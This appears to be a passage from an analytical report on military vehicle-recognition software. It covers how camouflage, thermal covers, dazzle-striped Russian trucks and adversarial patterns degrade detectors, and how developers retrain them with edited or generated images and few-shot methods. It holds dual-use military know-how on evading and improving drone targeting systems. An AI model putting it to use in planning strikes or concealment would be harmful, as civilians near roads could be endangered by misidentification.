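A detector depends on differences in brightness and colour, both between a vehicle and the ground and between one part of the vehicle and another. Paint that matches the ground reduces the contrast between the vehicle and its background. A net also reduces the contrast within the vehicle, because from a distance the camera blends it with what is behind it, as it does with cage wire. If the net's material covers a share f of the surface, N is the brightness of the net and V the brightness of the part behind it, the pixel's brightness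 is

L = fN + (1 − f)V.

For two neighbouring parts, such as the turret and the hull, the recorded difference is

L₁ − L₂ = (1 − f)(V₁ − V₂).

A net that covers 70 percent of a vehicle's surface leaves 30 percent of the contrast between turret and hull, not counting the effect of the shade it casts on both. At close range, the strips of cloth add edges, as the wires of a cage do, and break up the long edges of the hull.

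Branches do much the same and also stick out past the outline, making the silhouette ragged. They cover smooth painted steel with the texture of a bush, which the model has learned to treat as background. Cut leaves also dry out and change colour, so one covering can look several different ways within days.

Seasonal repainting changes a vehicle's colour but not its outline. A model that relies on dark green paint may fail on a tank whitewashed for winter, especially as the background turns white at the same time. Whitewash also wears off in patches, leaving unplanned patterns. Unlike a new kind of shed, this change recurs every year, so footage from a full year should include it. Training data that stop in October may not include the white tanks that the model has to recognise in December.

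Heat needs a different calculation, because a thermal camera records the infrared radiation leaving a surface, not the temperature itself. A surface at temperature T (in kelvin) emits part of this radiation and reflects the rest from surroundings at temperature T₀:

M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT₀⁴.

Here σ is a physical constant and ε is the emissivity, which runs from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a perfect emitter. Suppose an engine deck is at 57 °C and its surroundings are at 17 °C. A cover that gets as hot as the deck but has an emissivity of 0.5 would appear to be at about 39 °C. Keeping the outer surface cool with insulation and an air gap over the engine can work better. The numbers are approximate because the formula adds up all wavelengths and a real camera records only some of them.

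Multispectral covers combine several of these effects, with colours meant to deceive ordinary cameras and materials that reduce the heat or radar signature. A thermal cloak reduces a soldier's heat signature by putting a sheet between the body and the camera. The body keeps producing heat, so the cloak warms up where it touches the wearer, and warm air leaks out at the openings. Under a clear night sky, a sheet with low emissivity can also reflect the cold sky and appear as a dark patch on warmer ground. A model that has learned to find bright human figures could miss that patch even though it stands out.

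### The TNO camouflage experiment

The detector that Stein and colleagues trained on uncovered vehicles lost 29.8 points on vehicles with real camouflage, though the loss depended heavily on the type of covering. They could find public photographs of camouflaged vehicles for only seven of the 15 classes: the M1A2, Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks, the PzH 2000 and M109 howitzers, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle and the Fennek scout car. The scores are averages over three training runs.

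| Covering | Test images | Classes | mAP | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 7 | 86.6 | – |
| Foliage | 93 | 7 | 54.1 | 32.5 |
| Netting | 141 | 7 | 60.4 | 26.2 |
| Multispectral | 69 | 4 | 75.4 | 11.2 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 7 | 56.8 | 29.8 |

The team thinks this is because foliage and nets hide parts of the vehicle and break up its silhouette, while a multispectral cover mainly changes the surface texture and leaves the contours in place. This agrees with the TNO occlusion study, in which scattered masks did more harm than solid ones.

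However, the comparison is not quite fair to foliage and netting, because the multispectral photographs show only the Fennek, M1A2, CV90 and Leopard 2, not the T-90 or either howitzer. Those four are probably easier to tell apart than all seven, so the detector may have scored above 86.6 on plain pictures of them, which would make the true loss more than 11 points. The scoring may also raise the multispectral result, because mAP usually averages only over classes that appear in the test pictures. If the detector calls a Leopard 2 a T-90, the false T-90 alarm lowers the score only when the set also contains real T-90s. The 15-point gap between netting and multispectral covers is large enough that the order would probably stay the same in a fairer comparison, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

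The test used ordinary photographs from the web, so it also did not measure how well multispectral covers hide a vehicle from thermal cameras or radar, which is the main reason to buy them.

### Repairing the detector with edited pictures

The team then tried to repair the detector without giving it real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. It used two image editors that follow written instructions, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, to add foliage, netting or multispectral covers to the training photographs. This produced 1,080 edited pictures, three for every original, each with the same class label as its original.

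For the main comparison, a quarter of the training images were edited and the rest were repeated originals. As a simpler alternative to editing, the team drew black bars over 20 to 40 percent of each original.

| Added to the originals | Plain | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
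| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen edits, after fine-tuning the editor | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

The Qwen edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost, or 44 percent, without reducing performance on plain vehicles. Black bars recovered 5.8 points, even though they look nothing like camouflage. They force the detector to learn from the parts of the vehicle that remain visible. They helped with foliage and netting but not with multispectral covers, which supports the team's view that foliage and nets hurt detection by hiding parts of the vehicle. Adding bars to the Qwen edits gave no further gain.

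The detector's score on multispectral covers fell from 75.4 to 70.9 with ordinary Qwen edits. The team thinks the editor drew these covers badly because its training data included plenty of branches and nets but hardly any multispectral covers. An editor can therefore improve a detector only for coverings it can draw well, and a new military covering may be as rare in the editor's training data as in the detector's.

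A few real photographs can help with this. The team took 14 pictures of vehicles under multispectral covers, had Qwen remove the covers, and used the before-and-after pairs to train a small set of extra weights for the editor. The detector's score on multispectral covers rose from 75.4 to 76.5, but the three runs varied too much for this to be a clear gain. When edited pictures made up half of the training set, the score reached 79.8, but the detector did worse on other camouflage, and its score over all camouflage fell from 67.5 to 64.9.

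The scores depended heavily on the share of edited pictures in the training set. With Qwen edits at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the detector scored 69.9, 61.5, 63.8 and 54.9 on camouflage, and the last score was slightly below that of a detector trained on none. A detector trained only on Flux edits scored 30.0 on camouflage and 28.4 on plain vehicles. The detectors probably learned small flaws that the editing models leave in pictures and that real photographs lack. The team judged about a tenth of the edited pictures visibly faulty, but removing them made no consistent difference.

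The 13.1-point gain is the best of four mixtures, and the team picked the mixture by its test results. A developer facing a new covering might have no camouflaged photographs for making that choice. In this case, the developer could have chosen the same mixture using plain photographs, because the detector's score on them also peaked at 25 percent Qwen edits, but that may not happen every time.

The team tested only one detector, on close-up pictures taken from the ground, and had few pictures for some combinations of vehicle and covering. It also used plain photographs to choose which saved version of each detector to keep, so it may have discarded versions that worked better on camouflage. It is unknown how much of the repair would carry over to drone video.

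### Tyres on bombers

The old tyres Russia placed on its bombers' wings are an early example of a covering that may have been meant to confuse target recognition software. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* dates the first use of tyres to around August 2023. A satellite picture from 28 August shows them on the wings and central fuselage of a Tu-95MS at Engels-2 air base.

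TWZ suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones with image-matching seekers, which compare the camera's view with a stored reference picture. These seekers may not use a trained model, but tyres could affect systems with or without one. From above, an aircraft is mostly a long pale shape with clean edges, and rows of dark tyres break up that shape.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion of AI models and data that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". TWZ overstates her remark by treating it as confirmation of its theory, because she described an effect on models and not what the Russian crews intended. She also gave no figures. The tyres might also be crude padding against a drone's small warhead, and they could serve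 both purposes.

Other measures at Russian bases make it more plausible that the tyres were meant to mislead cameras. According to RFE/RL, Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, and TWZ mentions shading on warships in Crimea that broke up their silhouettes. But painted outlines can also fool a person looking at a satellite picture, so they don't show whom the tyres were meant to fool.

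### Striped trucks

The purpose of the black and white stripes on Russian trucks is clearer. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported the first striped truck, a KamAZ, on 30 May 2026, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. By 1 June TWZ had pictures of a second pattern, a swirling, leaf-like design on a Ural truck. Both patterns covered the wheels and tyres.

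Workshops were more likely trying several designs at once than adapting their patterns to Ukrainian countermeasures. RFE/RL suggested that such adaptation might already be happening, but two days between publications is very little time for someone to retrain a model and a crew to repaint a truck in response.

The trucks appeared during a Ukrainian campaign against Russian supply vehicles far behind the front. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that strikes 30 to 180 km from the front quadrupled from February to May. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. For these attacks, Ukraine used the Hornet, a cheap American-made drone whose developers had trained its software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment.

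www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), from a Russian outlet, describes the paint as a measure against the Hornet's optical system, and Russian military bloggers gave the same reason. The stripes also make a truck more conspicuous to people and offer no protection against a warhead, which leaves few other explanations. This is better evidence of deception aimed at the classifier than exists for the tyres. The missing piece is a test showing that the stripes lower a detector's score.

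Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the stripes would certainly affect a detector that had not been trained on anything like them. He named dark green paint and the letter Z as obvious cues for a model trained on Russian vehicles. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed that the paint would put the trucks "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of the training images. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Developers would need to retrain on thousands of images of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

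The TNO results suggest that a detector may not need "thousands" of real photographs. Stein's team improved its detector with 1,080 edited pictures and no real photographs of camouflage. Zebra stripes are also common in ordinary photographs, so an image editor should be able to add them to a truck more easily than it can draw a multispectral cover. No one has tested whether a detector trained on such pictures would recognise real striped trucks from the air.

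Ukrainian experts were more dismissive. According to UNIAN, they argued that the warship camouflage of the First World War misled optical rangefinders, and only for large ships at long distances. Because machine vision works on other principles, they considered the stripes practically pointless. They are right about the history, but De Cubber and Humphreys expect a model to fail because it wasn't trained on images of striped trucks, not because the stripes distort estimates of speed or distance. That failure could happen regardless of how the pattern worked on ships.

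SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI Era Dazzle Camouflage on KAMAZ Trucks* quotes a more practical objection from Defense Express, that an operator using a thermal camera may not notice the paint. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, makes the same point in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. Black stripes absorb more sunlight than white ones and can become warmer, so a thermal camera might record faint stripes on a sunny afternoon, but the hot engine would still be visible. Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI added in the France 24 article that the outcome depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the crew also hides the truck's heat.

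The effect of the stripes also depends on distance. If the stripes are 20 cm wide and the drone's camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 0.0006R at a distance R. The camera needs roughly one pixel per stripe to record the pattern, so it can record the stripes only within about 330 m. Farther away they blur into grey, though an 8 m truck seen from the side still spans about 40 pixels at 330 m. A drone searching from a kilometre away without a zoom lens would record a greyish truck, which is far less unusual than a striped one.

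If the stripes help, they would do so mainly while the drone's software is searching for targets. According to RFE/RL, a Hornet operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives on it. If the stripes stop the software from flagging a truck, the operator may never look at it. Once the operator has selected the truck, however, the stripes' high contrast should usually make lock-on tracking easier. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian defence innovation body, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. He said the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and the Ukrainians were continuously adapting, but gave no details.

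Retraining could turn the paint into a disadvantage. TWZ notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so a drone could be trained to detect the pattern itself. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on the pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. De Cubber gives a similar example, in which a model trained to recognise military buses mistakes school buses for them.

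Later reports don't settle whether the stripes worked. United24 Media (2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer, Kolesnyk, who insisted that the paint would not stop his side from burning the trucks, but he had every reason to say so. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes also doubted that they would affect modern algorithms, which is more telling because he had no such motive. In July, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) was still tentative, quoting Humphreys on what a model "may" fail to recognise. None of these accounts compares how often drones hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads. A simpler first test would be to run several detectors on the published photographs and on similar pictures of ordinary KamAZ trucks, though this would not reproduce the Hornet's software or its view from the air.

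### Designed patterns and ordinary camouflage

The stripes seem to have been improvised rather than optimised against a detector. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US defence department, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues found that optimised patterns are hard to use in the field. They consider ordinary methods often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

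The team first measured how much an attacker needs to know, using a small model that classified 73 percent of simple test images correctly. An attacker with a full copy of the model could alter the images so that accuracy fell to 8 percent. An attacker without the model's design or training data could still cut accuracy to 18 percent. Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection when the attacker could change every pixel.

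Changing a real object was much harder. The team printed patterns designed to defeat three detectors, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The patterns had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but in the field they interfered with the detectors only at low altitude, for example by making a detector identify the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet (30 m), the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the interference stopped. The team had full knowledge of all three detectors, so a real enemy would probably have done worse.

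The study concludes from this that a pattern would have to be as large as a football field to defeat surveillance from long range, and that moving vehicles can't use the method. It adds that even a pattern that worked in 99 percent of video frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. That figure assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools a detector in one will often fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer. Small attack drones also come far closer to their targets than the aircraft considered in the study, which weakens the argument about pattern size.

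In simulation, patterns designed to fool detectors hid fewer vehicles when they were made practical to apply. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, covered computer-generated vehicles with patterns and measured the net share of previously detected vehicles that three detectors then missed. In the more realistic of two simulations, an unrestricted pattern hid 70 percent of them. A pattern that a crew could apply with stickers, in five fixed colours and blocks about 15 cm wide with the windows left clear, hid 45 percent. Random patterns with similar blocks and colours hid 20 percent, and only 3 percent in the simpler simulation.

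The random patterns are the nearest comparison to the striped trucks, although they used colours taken from the background instead of black and white. They suggest that an unusual surface alone does limited harm to an overhead detector. Changing the vehicle's shape had a much larger effect. The detectors missed a strongly deformed vehicle with its normal colours 79 percent of the time, and missed a mildly deformed one with a blocky five-colour pattern about as often. This fits the TNO finding that coverings that disrupt the outline harm detection more than those that mainly change the surface. However, all of the vehicles were simulated, and the detectors were also trained on simulated images.

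Cheap objects can also work against radar detectors, at least until the other side retrains them. Zhang's team took radar images of vehicles and simulated adding a metal corner reflector, which is about a foot wide and returns a strong echo. The detector's score fell from 57 to 32 mAP, then recovered to 56 after retraining on images with reflectors. The reflectors' bright spots could also attract a human analyst's attention.

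Zhang and colleagues directly compared designed and crude methods only for sound. A program that recognised speakers was right 82 percent of the time on clean recordings and 70 percent after a designed attack. Its accuracy fell to 56 percent with added static and to 32 percent with a slightly lower sampling rate. The comparison was uneven because the designed attack targeted a different kind of speech program, but the crude methods required no knowledge of the program. Nets and branches have the same advantage, since a crew can use them without knowing which detector an enemy drone carries.

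## New vehicle types and a changing mix of vehicles

Since 2024, Russian and Ukrainian ground forces have replaced many of their vehicles with motorcycles, buggies, civilian cars and vans, and ground robots. Some of these replacements are new classes for a recognition model, and the replacements also change how common the old classes are.

### From armour to motorcycles, and partly back

Ukrinform's *British intel comments on Russian forces using light "all-terrain vehicles"* reports a British assessment that Russia had probably increased its use of all-terrain vehicles and motorcycles since early 2024, particularly at night. Russia had reportedly bought more than 2,100 Chinese Desertcross all-terrain vehicles. From late autumn 2024, Russian units added civilian vehicles and motorcycles to their armoured assaults, according to an Institute for the Study of War (ISW) assessment quoted by Kyiv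 Post. One assault near Zaporizhzhia included 41 motorcycles.

By 4 May 2025 a Ukrainian military spokesman was calling Russian motorcycle assaults a "standard tactic" (ISW, 2025). ISW attributes Russia's use of motorcycles to drone strikes and unsustainable armour losses, and does not mention recognition software as a reason.

Oryx, a volunteer project, lists the losses it can confirm from photographs or video. IStories' *The Russian Army is Losing Way Less Equipment Now. What’s the Reason?* (2025) compares Oryx's figures for Russian losses from June to August of each year.

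| Summer | Tanks lost | Other armoured vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 252 | 411 |
| 2023 | 274 | 468 |
| 2024 | 268 | 619 |
| 2025 | 83 | 189 |

Russia's armoured losses fell by 69 percent between the last two summers, which IStories attributes mainly to Russia using much less armour. Oryx had confirmed 4,113 tank losses by September 2025, and The Insider's *OSINT project Oryx puts Russia’s confirmed losses in Ukraine at 4,390 tanks* reports 4,390 by about June 2026. Tank losses therefore stayed low, at roughly 30 a month, compared with about 90 a month in the summer of 2024.

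Counts that include civilian vehicles show the change in proportions better. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), the analyst Chris Jones counted about 375 Russian vehicles lost in February 2024, around half of them tanks and fighting vehicles. A year later he counted about 1,100, of which 250 were tanks and fighting vehicles. Their share had fallen to 23 percent even though more of them were lost.

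*Scooters, Bikes, Cars and Golf Carts*, a Trench Art newsletter article from about May 2025, gives a higher but less reliable estimate that unarmoured vehicles made up 90 percent of Russian losses, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The article cites no data set, and its 25 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's count for early 2024.

UNN's *Russians increased the use of armored vehicles at the front* cites ISW's finding that Russian forces attacked mostly on motorcycles and buggies in the summer of 2025 and then began using somewhat more armour. On 9 October 2025 they sent 35 tanks and armoured vehicles, along with motorcycles, into a single assault, according to ISW.

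Both kinds of attack continued into autumn 2026. In October a Ukrainian brigade reported the year's largest motorcycle assault near Pokrovsk (Militarnyi, *155th Mechanized Brigade Repelled Largest Motorized Assault of Year Near Pokrovsk*, 2026). Militarnyi's *Russia Intensifies Offensive on Donbas Fortress Belt, Losing More Equipment* (2026) describes an assault on 13 November with three tanks, three infantry fighting vehicles and more than ten light vehicles. The next day Ukraine claimed 34 armoured vehicles, its highest daily figure of the year. The article also cites ISW's explanation that fog, wind and rain hamper Ukrainian drones and make armour easier to use. The mix may therefore change with the weather as well as from year to year, and a developer who drops the tank class in summer could need it again in November.

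The new vehicles also differ a lot from one another. In January 2026 the Ukrainian observer Kostyantyn Mashovets wrote that Russia planned to give its assault units more than 2,600 buggies, motorcycles and quad bikes from reserves, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia reshapes forces for positional warfare in Ukraine, ISW says* (2026). According to Шподарева, industry was to supply about 4,200 more in the first quarter, and the plan relied heavily on volunteers, donations and regional budgets. Vehicles obtained this way probably include many makes and models, so a few dozen pictures of one buggy would cover only part of the class.

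There is less evidence about Ukrainian vehicles. RUSI reports that both armies have turned to motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles for supply runs as well as assaults. Ukrainian troops also drove cars and armoured vehicles to supply Pokrovsk, and ISW reports that these got stuck on muddy roads there. Neither account includes the share of Ukrainian traffic that these vehicles make up.

Ground robots are now numerous, but counts of them disagree. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares the claim in its title with the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022. A claim for one year can't exceed a total for the whole war if both measure the same thing. The article's headline adds that, according to Ukraine, robot losses are forcing Russia to go back to using troops and armour for supply runs, which would change the mix of vehicles again.

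### What the loss counts miss

Oryx's list of Ukrainian losses (Janovsky, naalsio26 and colleagues, 2022) excludes civilian vehicles, which are a large part of what replaced the armour. By mid-2026 the list had a category for ground robots, but it still left out vehicles such as a soldier's own van. The list can therefore show that an army is losing fewer tanks, but not how many cars replaced them.

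Official claims include more vehicles but are harder to check. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *russian army suffers record losses in military vehicles* (2025), claimed 32,681 Russian vehicles and fuel tankers destroyed or damaged from January to 24 October 2025, or about 110 a day. It had claimed 4,720 for 2022 and 6,610 for 2023. By contrast, Trench Art's *Russia Parked Its Tanks In 2025—And Gained 30% More Ground* reports that vehicle losses recorded by WarSpotting, a database built from photographs, fell from 16 a day in 2024 to fewer than eight a day from about May 2025 to the end of that year.

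Different definitions, exaggeration and a shortage of photographs may each explain part of the gap. A burnt-out motorcycle probably gets photographed less often than a burnt-out tank. WarSpotting says on its *About us* page that its data can't be trusted and that the photographs online come nowhere near actual losses, though they may still be closer to them than official claims are.

Even a perfect count of losses would not show the mix of vehicles that a model encounters in use, because some types are easier to destroy than others. IStories quotes an expert who says that it often takes a dozen small drones to destroy a tank, while a motorcycle has no armour. Suppose, for illustration, that a light vehicle is three times as likely as an armoured one to be lost on each trip. Jones counts 250 armoured vehicles and 850 others, so light vehicles make up 77 percent of the losses, but they would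 make up only 53 percent of the trips. Motorcycles are also small and fast, so their share of trips could be higher than this if drones often miss them.

None of these counts includes civilian traffic, yet most false alarms on a supply road would come from it.

### Vehicles without a class

How a detector turns its raw scores into confidence scores partly determines whether it mislabels an object from a new class or discards it as background.

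Some networks use a formula called softmax, which makes the scores for all classes add up to 1. If z is the raw score for each class, the confidence for class k is

p(k) = exp(z for class k) / sum of exp(z) over all classes.

Suppose a classifier knows only cars, trucks and tanks, and gives a buggy raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The formula turns these into a confidence of 0.94 that the buggy is a car. A real car with raw scores of 9, 6 and 5 also gets 0.94, because only the differences between the scores matter. The buggy's low raw scores were a hint that it fitted none of the classes well, but the formula discards that information.

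Other networks, including many in the YOLO family, convert each class's raw score z to a confidence separately, using p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so the confidences can all be low at once. A motorcycle whose highest raw score is −2 gets a confidence of 0.12 and isn't displayed if the threshold is 0.5. Confident mistakes are still possible, since a quad bike with a raw score of 3 for "car" would get that label with a confidence of 0.95.

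Training can also teach a model to ignore an object. If the old footage contains unlabelled motorcycles, the loss function counts every box the model predicts around one as an error, and training lowers the model's scores for motorcycles. A model trained on such footage may miss motorcycles more often than one trained on footage without them.

*Visual prompt tuning and ensemble undersampling for one-shot vehicle classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2024) measured how badly a classifier can do on a vehicle type missing from its training. The TNO team used CLIP, the model family from the occlusion tests, and about 50 photographs of each of 13 military vehicle types. With only a written description of each type, CLIP recognised 47.7 percent of the vehicles. The team then trained it on 16 photographs of each of 12 types and tested it on the thirteenth, and repeated this until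 each type had been left out once.

After training on 12 of the 13 vehicle types, CLIP's recall on those 12 rose to 82.4 percent. Its recall on the type left out fell to 3.5 percent, below the 7.7 percent expected from picking one of the 13 names at random. CLIP could still choose the missing type's name and description, so training had biased it toward the other 12. An ordinary classifier has no label for a type left out of training, so its recall on that type would be zero.

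Recall varied widely between types, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points around the 3.5 percent mean. Since recall can't fall below zero, most types probably scored close to zero and one or two did much better. The study shows that a model can assign new vehicles to old classes, but it doesn't report how confident the wrong answers were, so the argument that a model would do this with high confidence rests on the formulas above. Every photograph also showed a vehicle for CLIP to name, so the study can't show how often a detector would mistake a new type for background.

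If a user receives alerts only for military classes, misclassifying a vehicle can have the same result as missing it. The user gets no alert for an armed buggy labelled "car", just as if the model had not detected it.

### Precision on a changing road

A changing mix also affects the known classes, since precision falls as targets become rarer. The numbers in this example are invented. A model looks for military trucks on a road with 1,000 vehicles. Its recall is 0.90 and its false alarm rate is 0.02. If military vehicles make up a share s of the traffic, its precision is

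precision = 0.90s / (0.90s + 0.02(1 − s)).

When half the vehicles are military trucks, precision is 0.978. When only 5 percent are, the same model's precision is 0.703.

Next, the army switches another 5 percent of the traffic to vans. The old model has no class for military vans and flags them as rarely as it flags civilian vehicles. The developers retrain it to detect them, which keeps recall at 0.90 but raises the false alarm rate to 0.10.

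| Situation | Military vehicles | Other vehicles | Military vehicles found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are military trucks | 500 | 500 | 450 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.978 |
| 5% are military trucks | 50 | 950 | 45 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.703 |
| 5% trucks and 5% military vans, old model | 100 | 900 | 46 | 18 | 0.46 | 0.719 |
| Same traffic, retrained model | 100 | 900 | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

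The retrained model finds 44 more military vehicles but also raises 72 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on what follows an alarm. An analyst who can zoom in on each vehicle may accept 90 false alarms, but a weapon that fires on an alarm would endanger civilians.

Even a good detector could have a false alarm rate of 0.10, because a van that an army has bought from a civilian dealer looks like any other van. If the model can't tell military vans from civilian ones, it has to flag nearly all of them to reach a recall of 0.90. With 82 civilian vans among the 900 other vehicles, it would produce 90 false alarms, about 74 of them for vans and 16 for other kinds of vehicle. Of the 132 vans in this traffic, 50 are military, so any given van has a 38 percent chance of being military. Training on more pictures of vans would make the model better at finding vans but wouldn't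 change that percentage.

A jammer on the roof, an anti-drone cage or soldiers climbing out could help distinguish a military van from a civilian one. Such cues may be too small to make out from a kilometre away, and a model can also come to rely on them as shortcuts, like those that failed when crews built sheds on their tanks. Location may help more. Civilian traffic is probably light within about 10 km of the front, in what Ukrainian troops call the kill zone, so most vans there may well be military. Ukraine's 2026 strikes on supply roads reached as far as 180 km behind the front, where assuming that a van is military would be much riskier.

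Developers can also correct the scores for the new proportions. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of military trucks and other vehicles gives a blurred shape a probability of 0.8 of being a military truck, or odds of 4 to 1. If such trucks are now 5 percent of the traffic, the odds become

4 × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.21,

which is a probability of 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would now drop the shape. This removes false alarms, but it also removes real trucks that look equally blurred, so recall falls. The method works only if the original scores are accurate probabilities and somebody knows the new proportions. Loss counts for a whole front are a poor substitute for the traffic on one road.

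### Adding a class with few pictures

In the same TNO study, the team tried to add the missing thirteenth type using a single photograph. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained a small set of extra inputs to each layer of its image network. The table gives recall in percent.

| Training | New type | Other 12 types |
|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions only | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| 16 photographs of each of the 12 other types | 3.5 | 82.4 |
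| The same, plus one of the new type repeated 16 times | 19.2 | 81.5 |
| One photograph of each type | 48.5 | 47.5 |
| Two stages, with 16 models | 69.6 | 78.3 |
| Two stages, with the first model as a fallback | 69.6 | 80.1 |

Repeating the one photograph 16 times gave the new type equal weight in training but added no variety, and recall reached only 19.2 percent. The better method started with the model trained on the 12 familiar types. The team made 16 versions of this model and trained each on one photograph of every type. All 16 used the same photograph of the new type but different photographs of the others, and the team averaged their scores to choose the answer. In the last row, the original model's answer was used whenever the 16 versions chose a familiar type.

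Performance on the old classes fell slightly, from 82.4 to 80.1 percent. The larger drawback is the computing required, because the software has to run 16 versions of the model on every picture. This might be acceptable for sorting video on a server, but it would be a heavy load for a small drone. The 69.6 percent figure is an average, and recall varied considerably among the new types.

Vehicles closer to civilian ones were easier to recognise. At a German test site, van Woerden's team filmed a car, a van, an electric utility vehicle and a decoy. CLIP named 80 percent of the pictures correctly without further training. With one photograph of each type and 16 models, recall was 86 percent on the new types and 88 percent on the others. Choosing among four very different objects is simpler than choosing among 13 military vehicles, but CLIP's original training on internet pictures probably helped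 too. Teaching a model to recognise a van takes little effort, but it may be impossible to tell from the picture whose van it is.

Another way to handle new vehicle types is to recognize vehicles by their parts. In *Part-aided military vehicle detection*, Henkel, Keilbach and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find a vehicle's parts and work out its type from them. In principle, a developer could then add a vehicle by describing it, say as a chassis with eight wheels and a small turret, without collecting pictures of it. The team reports significant improvements over an ordinary model, especially with little training data, and argues that users can check the model's answer by looking at the parts it found.

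This method should work on a new armoured vehicle built from familiar parts. It is less useful for a motorcycle or a plain van, which has no part that marks it as military. A shed or a net can also hide the parts the method relies on.

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO (2026) used image generators to supplement a small number of real photographs. They trained a detector called RF-DETR on 15 types of military vehicle, with either 8 or 24 real photographs of each. They used the same photographs to adapt a separate copy of the image generator FLUX to each type, and each copy produced 150 new pictures. In a second version, they used outlines taken from 3D models to control the vehicle's shape and pose. They also tried adding ordinary computer renderings of the 3D models.

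The table gives the mAP on 449 real photographs, where a correct detection needed an overlap of only 0.50.

| Training pictures | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated from outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated from outlines and 3D renderings | 82.7 | 89.3 |

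With all the artificial pictures added, eight real photographs did almost as well as 24 without them. The 3D renderings alone provided most of the gain. This helps a team that already has a 3D model of the new vehicle, but somebody has to build one for an improvised buggy or a robot that has just appeared at the front. The generator without outlines needs no 3D model, and it recovered eight of the missing 20 points.

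Besides the eight real photographs of each vehicle type, Fokkinga's team used ten more to choose which saved version of the detector to keep, so each type required 18 before final testing. The test pictures were mostly close-ups, and the team warns that flaws in the generated pictures could matter more for small or distant vehicles.

The experiment also involved training on all 15 types together, with equal numbers of photographs of each. A developer with thousands of pictures of tanks and eight of a new robot faces the kind of imbalance that van Woerden's team had with its single photograph. Fokkinga's results don't show how much adding a sixteenth type would reduce accuracy on the other fifteen.

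### One class for all vehicles

A developer could avoid many of these problems by training a model to find any vehicle instead of separate types. A motorcycle that replaces a personnel carrier would then still belong to a known class, and the new-class problem would become an appearance shift. General-purpose detectors, trained on large collections of civilian photographs, already recognize cars, trucks and motorcycles.

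In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues from TNO, other research institutes and several defence companies tested how well out-of-the-box detectors work on military footage. They compared six versions of YOLO with two transformer-based detectors. The footage, from military and testing sites in France and Norway, contained 5,269 labelled vehicles, including T-72s, howitzers, cars and vans. The civilian training data had no classes for military vehicles, so the team put all vehicle types in a single "vehicle" class. The only other class was "person".

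The best detector, a large version of RT-DETR, scored 29.3 mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.50. On aerial footage, the best score was 27.1, from a smaller version trained further on VisDrone, a collection of drone pictures of Chinese cities. Without that training, the smaller version scored 17.5 on the same footage. Training on VisDrone improved every detector on aerial footage but made them worse on ground footage.

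Small object size was a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar vehicles. No detector reached 10 mAP on small objects seen from the air under the stricter measure, which averages over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. On large objects, every detector without extra training scored at least 41 for both people and vehicles. The aerial footage came only from France and the ground footage only from Norway, so differences in landscape and weather may explain part of the gap between aerial and ground results.

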